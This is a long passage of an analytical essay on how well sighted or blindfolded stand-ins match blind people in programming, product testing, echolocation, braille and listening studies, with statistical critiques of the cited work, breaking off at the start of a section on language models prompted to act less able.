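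Some of the averages may not include all eight experts. *The GRIM test* (2016) describes a way of checking whether a published average of whole numbers is possible for a given number of people. If each person makes a whole number of errors, eight people can average 0.375 or 0.5 but not 0.40, which is possible with five people. If four of them made no errors and the fifth made two, the average would be 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.89, exactly the figures for the blind experts. Likewise, three sighted novices with four, five and seven errors would give 5.33 and 1.53. The full groups may still have produced these figures, because the measure is errors per block of code, and dividing by the number of blocks can produce other decimals. But if only five blind experts contributed to the writing results, the t value for writing time falls from 2.1 to about 1.9.

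The researchers also marked any trial longer than five minutes as failed, and they left three such trials out of the averages. This makes whichever group failed look faster than it was. If the failures came mostly from sighted participants, the real time gaps are larger than the published ones.

### Age, setting and listening speed

The groups differed in age as well as sight. Seven of the eight sighted experts were between 26 and 30. The blind experts ranged from their late twenties to their early seventies, and four were over 50.

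Age probably slowed the blind experts down. In *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021) measured the fastest computer speech that 1,409 people could understand. Listening speed fell with age, about twice as steeply among visually impaired people as among sighted people. Visually impaired participants under 45 were typically the fastest listeners, and those over 45 were typically the slowest. The blind experts' advantage might therefore be larger in a comparison with sighted programmers of the same age.

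Age could also have helped the blind experts, because older programmers have had more time to practise. Five of the eight sighted experts were graduate students or teaching assistants. Some of the blind experts may simply have been better programmers, and sorting people into "expert" and "novice" is too crude to rule that out.

Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah don't report how fast the voice spoke or whether participants could change its speed. People normally speak at 120 to 180 words per minute, according to Bragg and colleagues, while some experienced screen-reader users set their software as high as 500. If blind experts could choose a faster voice, they may have finished sooner just because they heard the code sooner, whatever their method.

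The blind participants took part over Zoom, while the sighted participants sat in a quiet office with the researchers. The sighted group had fewer possible distractions, but someone was watching them in person, and it's hard to say which mattered more.

The test editor was probably less helpful than the software some blind programmers use at work. According to GNOME's *Speech Preferences*, the Orca screen reader can announce indentation, which is useful for code, although the option is off by default. NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide* describes a similar option in NVDA, another screen reader. With such an option on, a blind programmer doesn't have to count spaces. The study therefore restricted the blind programmers too, and the gap could be larger when they use their usual software.

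### Blindness from birth or skill with audio

Three of the eight blind experts lost their sight at 16, 20 and 23, so the results don't simply compare people born blind with people who can see. All four blind novices were blind from birth, but they averaged 46 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent for the sighted experts, so a lifetime without sight didn't make up for weak programming. One of these novices misunderstood how a Python loop works, a mistake that has nothing to do with hearing.

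Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah conclude that programming expertise, rather than experience with audio, determines whether someone understands code by ear. The accuracy scores support this, but the times suggest that audio experience matters too, since blind programmers were faster than sighted ones at both skill levels. The difference was clearest when novices corrected errors, which took blind novices 107 seconds and sighted novices 237. The t for that difference is about 3.2, but each group had only four people.

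Experience with audio is also different from blindness. In the study by Bragg and colleagues, visually impaired people could follow speech at an average of 301 words per minute and sighted people at 297, but more than half of the visually impaired group did not use a screen reader. Those in this group who had used one for longer could generally follow faster speech, though the benefit shrank with age. The blind experts' advantage probably comes from some mixture of programming skill and years of working by ear. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah can't separate the two, because they don't report how long each person had used a screen reader.

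### What the sighted programmers predicted

The sighted experts came close to the blind experts' accuracy on short programs. All experts in both groups also correctly predicted what the programs would print.

The sighted group also gave a good estimate of how much programming skill helps blind people understand code by ear. Sighted experts were 36 points more accurate than sighted novices, and blind experts were 33 points more accurate than blind novices. Experts also read faster than novices, by 44 seconds in the sighted group and 50 in the blind group. The estimate was much worse for error correction, where experts were 141 seconds faster than novices in the sighted group but only 35 seconds faster in the blind group.

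The sighted experts were a poor guide to blind experts' speed and an even worse guide to their methods. A company that watched only sighted programmers might build a tool for remembering lists and explaining error messages. It would have little reason to work on cursor tracking, because those programmers seldom kept track of the cursor.

The close match in accuracy hides part of this difference. In the reading task, the sighted experts were asked directly about indentation, so they counted the spaces, which may be one reason they took longer. When they wrote code, nobody asked about indentation, and they often didn't check it until later. Asking for a piece of information directly can't show whether the stand-in would have looked for it unprompted.

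The match may also depend on the programs being short. Blind experts could keep more than ten statements in mind after a quick pass, and two of them handled programs of 15 statements with six levels of nesting. Sighted experts managed six to eight statements and up to four levels. The 30-line limit made it possible to compare the groups, but it also kept the tasks closer to what sighted programmers new to listening can manage. With a 100-line program, the sighted experts might have lost track of the structure and fallen behind in accuracy as well.

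The sighted programmers might also have improved with more practice. Each participant had a single session of 60 to 90 minutes, which gave most of the sighted programmers very little practice at working by ear. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah suggest following sighted programmers for longer to see how their methods change.

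## Blindfolded people in place of blind people in product tests

In a position paper on how accessibility researchers choose participants, Sears and Hanson object to most uses of stand-ins. They criticise researchers who simulate a disability, such as with blindfolds or noise-dampening headphones, and those who skip the simulation because they assume the disability doesn't affect the task. They cite research in which blind and blindfolded people explored graphs presented as sound. The two groups made similar numbers of errors, but the blind users gave twice as many commands, returned more often to check their starting point, and moved through the graphs differently.

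According to *VIP-Sim*, they accept non-representative users only for preliminary evaluations. *Helping Blind People Grasp* (2025) describes such an evaluation, of a bracelet that vibrates to guide the wearer's hand to an object. Its designers tested it on blindfolded people first, then changed the navigation method and tested it with blind people. One blind participant grasped 9 out of 10 objects. Because the navigation method changed, the two sets of results don't measure the proxy gap, but the early tests helped get the device ready.

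Most researchers who replace blind people with sighted people seem to follow this rule. Brulé, Tomlinson and colleagues (2020), in *Review of Quantitative Empirical Evaluations of Technology for People with Visual Impairments*, examined 243 evaluations from 178 papers. Sighted people replaced visually impaired people in 19 of the evaluations, and 16 of those were pilot studies or tests done while the design could still change. Brulé and colleagues also think sighted people may be able to test simple actions, but not a device for more cognitive work, because visual impairment affects education, knowledge and how people picture things.

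Some studies still include blindfolded people in their main results. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, compares 22 systems and finds that only five had confirmed blind or low-vision testers. Even in those five, 21 of the 82 participants were blindfolded sighted people.

### Conversations through artificial eyes

*Can blindfolded users replace blind ones in product testing?* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared blind and blindfolded people in conversations that tested E-Gaze, a pair of glasses that displays artificial eyes so that the wearer appears to make eye contact. In one of the two experiments, the wearer also had a wristband that vibrated when the other person looked at the artificial eyes.

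The 80 participants were students in China. Twenty pairs had a blind and a sighted student, and the other twenty had a blindfolded and a sighted student. Each pair had four ten-minute conversations, one for each version of the device, on everyday topics such as a favourite family member. After each conversation, both students rated their agreement with 36 statements about it, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements form six scales, and the last column gives the proxy gap.

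| Scale | Blind | Blindfolded | Sighted partners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the partner (co-presence) | 4.97 | 5.83 | 5.24 | +0.86 |
| Attention given and received | 4.93 | 5.58 | 4.63 | +0.65 |
| Understanding the message | 4.67 | 6.31 | 4.74 | +1.64 |
| Understanding feelings | 4.00 | 5.58 | 4.29 | +1.58 |
| Emotional influence on each other | 4.83 | 5.26 | 4.31 | +0.43 |
| Influence on each other's behaviour | 4.50 | 5.77 | 4.53 | +1.27 |

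The blindfolded students gave the highest ratings on all six scales. Qiu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because earlier work describes blindfolded people as frustrated and fearful. In their discussion, they treat the differences from the blind students as significant on every scale except attention and emotional influence.

Qiu and colleagues think that losing sight for a short time made the blindfolded students concentrate harder on talking. In interviews, one blindfolded student reported listening more attentively than usual, and another talked more because eye contact could no longer add emphasis. Some also drew on their visual experience. One pictured the partner with wavy, brown, shoulder-length hair and the face of a classmate who had a similar voice. A blindfold doesn't remove this ability to picture people, although it's unclear whether imagining a face helps anyone understand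 a message. The researchers didn't interview the blind students about the conversations, so they couldn't compare the two groups' accounts.

### Age, schooling, city and eyesight

The two kinds of pair differed in much more than the blindfold. Pairs with a blind student met in Yangzhou, had an average age of 16.8, and included nobody who had gone beyond the eleventh grade. The other pairs met in Shanghai, had an average age of 22.6, and consisted entirely of university students.

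Qiu and colleagues adjusted their analysis for age, but that adjustment depends on having people of the same age in both groups. The Yangzhou students were 15 to 20 and the Shanghai students 18 to 30, so their ages overlapped little. The groups did not overlap at all in schooling or city, so no statistical method can separate the effect of blindness from the effects of those two differences. University students may be more confident that they understand people. The blind students also took longer to answer the questionnaire (20 to 25 minutes, compared with 15 to 20), and Qiu and colleagues say they spent some of that time understanding the questions.

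Friendship may have mattered too. One blindfolded student said she often talked to her partner and that the conversation felt almost the same as usual. The blind students came from a special education school and their partners from elsewhere, so those pairs were probably strangers more often.

The sighted partners' ratings could have helped settle this. If the city or the schooling caused the higher ratings, the sighted students in Shanghai should also have rated their conversations higher than those in Yangzhou did. But Qiu and colleagues published only one average for all 40 sighted partners. They note that this average is close to the blind students' average and suggest that results from sighted people largely apply to blind people. However, half of the sighted partners had talked with the blind students, and two people may well rate the same conversation alike.

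The word "blind" is also imprecise here, since only nine of the 20 blind students met the World Health Organization's definition of blindness. Four had severe visual impairment and seven had moderate impairment, which can mean seeing at 6 metres what most people see at 18 or a little farther. All 20 wore opaque eye masks under the glasses. The masks took away vision that the 11 students with more sight normally had, so those students were partly simulating blindness themselves.

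Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these nine students in the blind group, and all six scales again differed significantly between groups. But that test compares blind, blindfolded and sighted students all at once, so a difference between the blindfolded students and their sighted partners can make the result significant, whatever the nine blind students answered. Qiu and colleagues didn't publish the averages for the nine, and the repeat analysis doesn't remove the differences in age, schooling and city.

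The study shows that these blindfolded students would have been a bad substitute for these blind students, but it can't show that blindness lowers the quality of conversation or that a blindfold raises it. A company that tested the glasses only in Shanghai would have overestimated, by 1.64 points on a seven-point scale, how well users in Yangzhou felt they understood their partners. This matters because university students are convenient stand-ins, and many of the people who need a product are not university students. The result applies only to ratings, since nobody checked how much either group had understood.

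A fairer experiment would blindfold sighted pupils of the same age in Yangzhou and pair everyone with strangers. It would also compare which of the four versions of the glasses each group prefers. On four of the six scales, the effect of the version differed significantly between blind, blindfolded and sighted students, which could mean that the groups rank the versions differently. Qiu and colleagues were right to set this result aside, because they had combined two experiments with different sets of versions. "Version 3" meant randomly moving eyes in one experiment and a vibrating wristband in the other.

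### Walking, touch and drawing by sound

Blindfolded people tend to do worse when the task depends on skills that blind people use every day. In *A Pilot Study of Collaborative Accessibility*, Zeng and Weber (2015) tested a system that helps blind people find the entrance of an unfamiliar building. They had five blind and five blindfolded people use it, and their measures included time, walking speed and success rate. According to Qiu and colleagues, the blind participants did significantly better because they already had good orientation and mobility skills. This is a case of missing adaptation, because a blindfolded tester who gets lost may be struggling with walking without sight rather than with the system. The designer could then change a part of the system that isn't causing the problem.

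With five people in each group, only a very large difference can be statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate its size. Zeng and Weber's result is decent evidence that blindfolded people are slower than blind people, but a poor basis for estimating how much slower.

A larger study of touch, by Leo and colleagues (2018), supports the same conclusion. It tested symbols for small tactile displays, which people read by feeling raised pins. Qiu and colleagues report that the 19 blind participants identified the symbols much faster than either the 20 blindfolded people with low vision or the 22 blindfolded people with full sight. People who get by on limited sight may have had little reason to practise reading by touch. Having some visual impairment doesn't make a person a good stand-in for someone who is blind, which is another reason to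 be careful with the results from the 11 masked students in Yangzhou.

Kamel and Landay (2002), in *Sketching images eyes-free*, tested a drawing program called IC2D with eight visually impaired and eight blindfolded sighted people. The program divides the screen into nine squares, arranged like a telephone keypad. Each square can be divided into nine smaller squares, and each of those can be divided again, giving a grid of 27 by 27 positions. The user presses a number to move to a square, and a voice announces where the user is and what is there.

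In one of the three tasks, participants explored a picture and described it. The visually impaired group was faster (U = 13, p = .05) and more confident (U = 11, p = .03), and judges gave its descriptions higher marks (U = 7, p = .007). U comes from comparing each person in one group with each person in the other, which makes 64 pairs here. A U of 7 means the blindfolded person got the higher mark in only 7 of those pairs, counting a tie as half. Qiu and colleagues list this study among those that found no significant difference, which is wrong for this task.

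The blindfolded participants often had to open the help menu to find out where they were, while the visually impaired participants rarely needed help. The blindfolded participants also called the experience "intense".

### Why eight people per group cannot show equality

Across the three tasks, the visually impaired participants averaged 7 minutes per task and the blindfolded participants averaged 8.5. A study with so few participants can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result does not show that blindfolded people are an adequate substitute, though readers sometimes interpret it that way.

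The chance that a study detects a difference of a given size is called its power. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For a comparison of two groups with n people in each, the smallest Cohen's d that a study can detect with that power is roughly:

d ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard of p < .05, and the 0.84 from the aim of 80 percent power. With eight people per group, the formula gives 1.4, and an exact calculation for such small groups gives about 1.5. With a difference that large, if the skill follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen member of the better group would beat a randomly chosen member of the other about 86 percent of the time.

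Suppose instead that blind people are better at some task by d = 0.5, a difference that would still matter to a designer. A study with eight people per group would find a significant difference only about 15 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 64 people per group. The median evaluation in the review by Brulé and colleagues had 12 participants in total.

Sears and Hanson warn that researchers who find no significant difference between disabled and non-disabled participants often combine them into one larger group. This makes the study look stronger, but the average may describe neither group. Evidence that the groups are equal requires a different calculation, an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) describes as ruling out any difference large enough to matter.

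### Tests where blindfolded people kept up

Like the programming comparison, *An Affordable Vibrotactile Surface for Tactile Figure Recognition* (2026) found similar accuracy but different speeds and methods. Participants felt figures on a vibrating surface and named them with the help of a reference sheet. Blind participants were right in 17 of 28 trials (61 percent) and blindfolded sighted participants in 23 of 35 (66 percent). The blind participants took a median of 40 seconds, while the blindfolded participants took 135 seconds.

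The match in accuracy is quite uncertain. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 19 points in the blind group's favour to 29 points in the blindfolded group's favour, and even this interval treats the trials as independent, although the same people did several. The difference in time is too large for such uncertainty to explain. Blind participants moved smoothly over the surface and checked the sheet with the other hand or in the same movement, while blindfolded participants searched in short passes with many pauses. Both groups had trouble with the plus sign and the diagonal, so blindfolded testers could have warned the designers about those two figures.

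Some studies of touch, including two in the review by Qiu and colleagues, have instead found that blindfolded people do better than blind people. Douglas and Willson (2007) had eleven blind and eleven blindfolded people compare sizes by touch. The groups were equally accurate, but the blind group took 50 percent longer. Awada and colleagues (2013) tested simple shapes on a vibrating touch screen. Blindfolded people gave 8 percent more correct answers than people born blind and 28 percent more than people who had lost their sight later.

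Perhaps sighted people know the outlines of many shapes from seeing them, while a vibrating touch screen is so unusual that blind people's practice with braille or raised maps is little help. If so, people who had once been able to see should have done better than people born blind, but they did worse. These two groups had only seven and six members, so chance or age could easily explain the difference. The vibrating surface from 2026 seems to require much the same skill as the touch screen, yet blind participants were clearly faster on it. The description "recognising shapes by touch" is evidently too broad to predict whether blind or blindfolded people will do better. That can depend on the device and on whether the researchers measure time or accuracy.

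The help that participants receive also matters. In *Identification of Textured Tactile Pictures in Visually Impaired and Blindfolded Sighted Children*, Vinter, Orlandi and Morgan (2020) gave children aged 3 to 8 textured pictures from real tactile books. Before touching each picture, the children heard the book's title or the accompanying text, as they would when reading at home. Blind children named more pictures correctly than in earlier studies with raised-line drawings, and their scores did not differ from those of blindfolded sighted children of the same age. The title or text narrowed down what a picture could show, so both groups relied less on skill in recognizing shapes by touch.

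### Simulated low vision

Most visually impaired people have some sight, which a blindfold can't imitate. Researchers instead use special glasses or software that blurs or covers part of what a sighted person sees. These simulations might seem more promising than blindfolds, because both the tester and the person being imitated use their eyes.

*VIP-Sim* cites a systematic review of 277 publications by Kasowski and colleagues, who concluded that it remains unclear whether simulated vision loss matches what visually impaired people see. They found only two studies with simulations firmly based on patients' data. *VIP-Sim* also examines 24 simulators and reports that the makers of 20 had not involved visually impaired people.

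A mark on a pair of simulation glasses stays in place when the wearer's eyes move, whereas a blind spot in a damaged eye moves with the person's gaze. Designers often draw macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, as a black blob in the middle of the picture. People with the disease have called this unrealistic and describe fuzzy patches and bending lines instead. The simulator VIP-Sim tracks the user's gaze with a webcam. Seven visually impaired people helped adjust its effects, and five felt that it reproduced their own impairment well.

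That checks how the simulation looks, and a simulation can look right without making a sighted person perform like someone with the impairment. Someone who has had a central blind spot for years may have learned to look slightly to one side of an object, which a designer trying the software for ten minutes won't have learned to do. Two studies that VIP-Sim cites come closer to testing performance. Jones and colleagues simulated the vision loss of glaucoma, and their sighted participants seemed to have similar difficulties with tasks to people with the disease, although the simulation relied on medical publications and one patient's account. Jo and colleagues used simulated vision loss to develop a device that improves how people scan their surroundings, and later tested the device with visually impaired people. The second approach is safer because it doesn't depend on the simulation being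 right.

### Scores, rankings and methods by task

*Use of an Indoor Navigation System by Sighted and Blind Travelers* (Giudice, Guenther and colleagues, 2020) is an encouraging example for designers who only need to rank designs. It tested a phone system that either described each part of a route when the traveller reached it or described the whole route at the start, for the traveller to remember. Sighted and blind travellers both did better with the step-by-step version, and by a similar amount. This is hardly surprising, since almost anyone would rather not memorise a route through a large university building. Comparing two versions that differ less obviously would be a harder test.

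The table compares the stand-ins with blind or visually impaired people on each task.

| Task | Work | Stand-ins' result | Did ranking or method carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Qiu and colleagues | Higher self-ratings | Ranking unclear |
| Finding an entrance | Zeng and Weber | Worse | Unknown |
| Tactile symbols | Leo and colleagues | Much slower | Unknown |
| Describing pictures explored by sound | Kamel and Landay | Slower, less confident, lower marks | Method differed |
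| Comparing sizes by touch | Douglas and Willson | Faster, equally accurate | Unknown |
| Shapes on a vibrating touch screen | Awada and colleagues | More accurate | Unknown |
| Figures on a vibrating surface | *An Affordable Vibrotactile Surface for Tactile Figure Recognition* | Much slower, similar accuracy | Method differed, some errors alike |
| Tactile pictures, with children | Vinter and colleagues | Similar scores | Unknown |
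| Following an indoor route | Giudice and colleagues | Similar benefit from live guidance | Ranking carried over |

Only the last row has a clear result about ranking. Yet Brulé and colleagues found that researchers who replace blind people with sighted ones generally do so to choose which version blind people will test later. If the stand-ins choose badly, blind people never test the better version.

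## How practice and years of blindness change performance

The blindfolded people in these product tests were mostly new to working without sight, while many of the people they stood in for had done it for years. Training might close part of the gap. A sighted person can learn a technique in weeks but can't quickly gain decades of daily practice, and no sighted adult can relive childhood without vision. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of training, long experience and early blindness by teaching the same new skill to blind and sighted beginners, by comparing people with more and less experience, and by comparing people who lost their sight at different ages.

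### Ten weeks of echolocation

Echolocation means using echoes to detect what is nearby. Some blind people click with their mouths and listen for the echoes from walls, doorways or parked cars. Few people learn to do this, so blind and sighted adults can start learning it with almost the same skill.

In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) taught echolocation to 14 sighted people and 12 people with vision loss from birth or early infancy. The training took 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks. In one task, trainees stood in front of two discs, one above the other, and clicked for up to 14 seconds to work out which was larger. They began 33 centimetres away and moved back when they did well. In another, they used a keyboard to move through a virtual maze while headphones played the clicks and echoes recorded at each position. They also spent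 half an hour of each session using clicks to find their way around real corridors, gardens and streets.

The comparison group was seven blind experts who had echolocated daily for more than ten years. Only three of them did the disc task and four did the maze, each in a single session. The trainees' first-session figures come from a later paper on the same people, *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults* (Norman, Hartley and Thaler, 2024).

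| Group | Discs, first session | Discs, last session | Maze, first session | Maze, session 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted beginners | 56% right | 84% right | 104 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Blind beginners | 53% right | 74% right | 137 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Blind experts | 91% right | – | 67 seconds | – |

Before clicking, trainees also guessed which disc was larger from the ordinary sounds in the room. Those guesses never rose above the 50 percent expected by chance, so the improvement came from the clicks.

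The sighted beginners finished 10 points ahead of the blind beginners on the discs, but they were much younger, with a median age of 26 compared with 45. In the last six sessions, when the mazes were harder, the sighted group did better on time, collisions and mazes completed. None of these differences remained significant after adjustment for age, though two came close. Blindness didn't predict how much a person improved. But the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a large difference between them, of about d = 1.1, so blindness could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

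*Perceiving depth beyond sight* also found that blind and sighted people learned a different technique equally well. They judged depth from a code made of sounds, which was new to all of them.

The comparison with experts is harder to interpret. In the disc task, the experts stood a metre away, farther than the trainees typically did, so the difference between 84 and 91 percent probably understates their lead. In the maze, the sighted trainees eventually beat the experts' time by 26 seconds. But by session 14 they had attempted 234 mazes, while the experts were using the keyboard system for the first time. In their first session, the trainees were much slower than the experts. Some of the trainees' improvement was skill at this particular laboratory task, although they did equally well in mirror-image mazes they hadn't practised.

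The trainees had practiced for 40 to 60 hours. *Object recognition via echoes*, another laboratory study, recruited blind experts with an estimated 10,000 hours or more of experience. Such experience seems to matter most outside simple tests. *The Flexible Action System*, a study of walking by echolocation, concludes that people need experience before they can use clicks to control their speed and path almost as well as they can with sight.

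Learning to echolocate doesn't seem to sharpen hearing in general. In *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization* (Thaler and Norman, 2021), blind people who took a ten-week course learned a technique for using echoes but became no better at telling where ordinary sounds came from.

### Braille after five days and after nine months

Braille takes much longer to master, and a total blindfold speeds up early learning only a little. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned sighted adults to wear a blindfold either day and night for five days or only during training and tests. Both groups spent four to six hours a day on braille lessons and another two on games such as tactile dominoes.

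On the fifth day, the people who wore the blindfold continuously made errors on 24.3 percent of braille characters, while the comparison group made errors on 29.7 percent. Only seven people in one group and eight in the other had complete results. The comparison group also spent at least six hours a day blindfolded, so the study measures the benefit of keeping the blindfold on between lessons. The groups improved equally on two simpler tests of touch. Merabet and colleagues tested no blind people, and telling characters apart is much simpler than reading a page.

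Bola, Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues (2016), in *Braille in the Sighted*, followed sighted learners for nine months. Of the 36 people who began, most of them teachers or students in special education, 29 finished. The learners did 10 to 30 minutes of blindfolded exercises a day, or between 45 and 135 hours in total. At the start, 26 of the 29 couldn't read any words by touch. By the end, the group averaged 6 words per minute and the best reader managed 17, but two people still couldn't read a word.

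People blind from birth or early childhood usually average 80 to 120 words per minute, so the proxy gap was −74 words per minute even at the low end of that range. But the sighted adults weren't unusually slow learners. Bola and colleagues cite two studies in which blind schoolchildren gained an average of 6 to 9 words per minute each year. If the adults improved at that rate, they would need another 8 to 12 years to reach 80 words per minute.

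The comparison with children is rough. The adults were highly motivated, and they had less to learn than a child who is new to reading, because they could already read print and nearly all of them knew the braille alphabet by sight. The comparison still suggests that most of a blind reader's advantage over these learners comes from years of reading.

People who lose their sight later in life usually read braille two to three times more slowly than those who lost it early, and some never learn it. Brain development could explain this, but late-blind people have also had fewer years of practice, often lack teaching designed for adults, and may be learning when their sense of touch is already declining.

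Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether losing vision is enough to improve touch. Bola and colleagues describe one in which blind people had finer touch than sighted people on their fingers but not on their lips, which both groups use about equally. This suggests the improvement comes from practice. In another, blind people who didn't read braille had touch as fine as those who did, which suggests that blindness itself is enough.

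### Fast speech and early practice

Screen-reader users get daily practice at understanding fast computer speech. In the online listening test by Bragg and colleagues, visually impaired and sighted people had nearly the same average listening speed, but blind people were far more likely to be among the best listeners. Fifty-six of the 1,409 participants could follow speech at one of the two highest speeds with no mistakes except small slips in typing out sentences. They included 20 of the 108 blind participants (18.5 percent) and 28 of the 1,141 sighted ones (2.5 percent).

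The averages also depend on who is in the visually impaired group. The first 453 people took the test in a two-month round for which the researchers sought out blind and low-vision participants. In that round, visually impaired people averaged 334 words per minute and sighted people 297. Another 125 visually impaired people joined over the following months, but only seven of them were blind, and the visually impaired group's average fell to 301. A sighted stand-in who matches the average visually impaired person may therefore be much slower than a typical blind screen-reader user.

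Among visually impaired participants, the researchers' statistical model gives the benefit of each extra year with a screen reader as roughly:

gain per year = 3.08 − 0.06 × age

In Bragg and colleagues' model, an extra year of practice at age 20 goes with a speed about 1.9 points higher on the 1-to-100 scale of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. At age 50, the difference is only about 0.1 points. They suspect that the benefit comes from starting young. But they tested each participant only once, and most of those who had started young were still young. The model therefore can't show how much a sighted 30-year-old would gain from a year of practice.

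Some sighted people can follow fast speech without such practice. Of the 28 sighted participants among the best listeners, 27 didn't use a screen reader. A researcher who only needs people with this ability could find them with a short listening test, though these people would still have to learn a screen reader's commands.

### A task that is harder for people born blind

Growing up without vision can also make a task harder. In *Temporal Cues Influence Space Estimations in Visually Impaired Individuals*, Gori, Amadeo and Campus (2018) played three sounds in a row to 17 blind and 17 sighted adults. The first came from the left, the third from the right, and the second from somewhere in between. Participants had to say whether the second sound was closer in space to the first or to the third.

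When the pauses between the sounds were equal, the blind group did much worse. In earlier tests by some of the same researchers, people born blind needed at least three times the usual difference in position, and some could only guess.

The researchers then changed the pauses. When a longer distance came with a longer pause, the blind participants did as well as the sighted ones. When a longer distance came with a shorter pause, they did worse than before, and some consistently gave the wrong answer. The pauses made no significant difference to the sighted participants. The blind participants seem to have used the length of the pauses to work out distance.

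The problem is quite specific. In *What happens to your hearing if you are born blind?*, a commentary on the earlier tests, King (2014) points out that the same blind people could locate a single sound as well as sighted people could. They could also tell whether the middle sound was closer in time to the first or the last, so they had understood the task and remembered the sounds. The original researchers think children need vision to calibrate their sense of where sounds are. King notes that, if so, people who lose their sight later should not have this difficulty.

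That calibration is a leftover ability that a blindfold doesn't undo, and practising under the blindfold wouldn't remove it either. For example, a navigation app might play one beep each for a door, a lift and a staircase, from left to right. Blindfolded testers might place all three correctly however long the pauses between beeps, while some users born blind would think the lift was closer to the door because its beep came sooner after the door's. The testers' results would give the designer no reason to adjust the timing.

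Findings on other kinds of spatial hearing are also mixed. Voss (2016) reviewed the research in *Auditory Spatial Perception without Vision* and found nearly as much evidence of deficits in blind people as of exceptional ability. People blind from an early age tend to be better at locating sounds from left to right, but they are worse at judging a sound's vertical position, according to *Monaural auditory spatial abilities in early blind individuals*. These deficits may not be permanent, since *The Topo-Speech sensory substitution system as a method of conveying spatial information* cites research in which blind people became better at locating things after dedicated training.

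People who lost their sight early may use a different method from late-blind and sighted people, even when their scores match. *Adults' spatial scaling of tactile maps* describes a common pattern in spatial tests, in which early-blind people rely on words or remembered movements, while late-blind and sighted people picture the layout. A sighted stand-in is therefore likely to resemble a late-blind person more closely than an early-blind one.

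### Changes in the brain

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, normally processes signals from the eyes. In many blind people it also responds to touch and sound, and wearing a blindfold can produce a similar change within days. On the fifth day of an experiment by Merabet and colleagues, the visual cortex responded more to touch in people who had worn a blindfold continuously than in the comparison group. In a second experiment, the researchers briefly disrupted this area with magnetic pulses. Errors on braille characters rose from 21 to 29 percent in the blindfolded group and hardly changed in the comparison group.

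Both effects had disappeared 24 hours after the blindfold came off. New nerve connections are unlikely to grow and vanish so quickly, so Merabet and colleagues think the blindfold exposed connections that already existed. They suggest slower, more permanent changes could follow if the loss of vision continued.

Echolocation training may also affect the visual cortex, but the evidence is weak. In the 2024 study, Norman and colleagues scanned their 26 trainees before and after the course. Afterwards, the visual cortex responded more to clicks with echoes than to clicks alone, and the average increase was similar in blind and sighted people. But in the left half of the brain, only 7 of the 12 blind trainees and 8 of the 14 sighted ones showed this increase. The researchers made 18 such comparisons across different brain regions and sounds. Three showed a significant effect of training, with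 p values between .03 and .05, and chance alone would produce about one. They also found no sign that the trainees whose brains changed most had improved most.

Other training has changed blind and sighted brains differently. The review *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation* describes an experiment by Rimmele and colleagues in which sighted people and people born blind trained their memory for sounds. The training strengthened connections between brain areas at a slow rhythm of brain activity in the sighted group and at a faster one in the blind group.

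Sighted people sometimes show more activity in the visual cortex than blind people do. In *Stronger responses in the visual cortex of sighted compared to blind individuals*, 16 early-blind and 16 blindfolded sighted people did a version of the three-sound task, and the sighted group had the stronger response. These differences may not matter to a designer who only needs to know whether people can use a product. But blindfolded people are a risky substitute in research on how blind people's brains work, even if both groups get the same scores.

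### Hundreds of hours under a blindfold

The longest simulations are part of the training for mobility instructors, who teach blind people to travel with a cane. Silverman describes an American certificate that requires students to spend at least 400 hours in blindfold training before starting coursework. They typically complete 500 to 750 hours of travel training by the time they qualify. Most of this training takes place at rehabilitation centres for blind people.

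| Group | Approximate hours of practice |
|---|---|
| Blindfolded students, Silverman and colleagues | 0.5 |
| Sighted programmers, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah | 1 to 1.5 |
| Five-day braille programme, Merabet and colleagues | 30 to 40 |
| Echolocation course, Norman and colleagues | 40 to 60 |
| Nine-month braille course, Bola and colleagues | 45 to 135 |
| Mobility instructors, Silverman | 500 to 750 |
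| Expert echolocators, *Object recognition via echoes* | 10,000 or more |

The instructors are probably the best sighted stand-ins for blind cane users, but this is a guess based on their hours of blindfold training. Silverman cites no comparison between them and blind experts, and wrote that researchers had yet to assess the training's effects. Even 750 hours is only about 19 full working weeks, and the instructors can see again whenever they take off the blindfold. Researchers could send the instructors and experienced blind travellers along the same unfamiliar routes and record their times, wrong turns, collisions, and the sounds and landmarks they used. The blind group should include people who lost their sight at different ages.

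### When a trained sighted person is a fair stand-in

Trained sighted people work best as stand-ins for blind people when the technique is new to both groups. Someone designing an echolocation course could use sighted trainees to estimate how much beginners improve in ten weeks, provided the trainees are about the same age as the intended students. They would be less useful for measuring how much the course helps in daily life, because they can already see the obstacles that blind students learn to hear. Three months after the training by Norman and colleagues, all 12 blind participants said their mobility had improved. One no longer hit his head on an open cupboard door, because he could hear it.

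Weeks of training are unlikely to make sighted people good stand-ins for blind people at a skill blind people use every day. After nine months, a sighted braille learner might be able to tell whether a short label is legible, but their reading speed would not show how long a blind reader needs for a page. Fast listening is a partial exception, because researchers can select sighted people who already do it well. More practice at judging distances between sounds would not make a sighted person a better stand-in for someone born blind.

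## Language models told to act less able than they are

A language model told to act like a kindergartener is only pretending to be limited, whereas a blindfolded person really cannot see, even if they have had little practice living without sight. The main risk is therefore that the model will use abilities a kindergartener lacks. Several studies from 2026 measured how much models still used such abilities, and a few found ways to get more realistic results.

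### How a role prompt works

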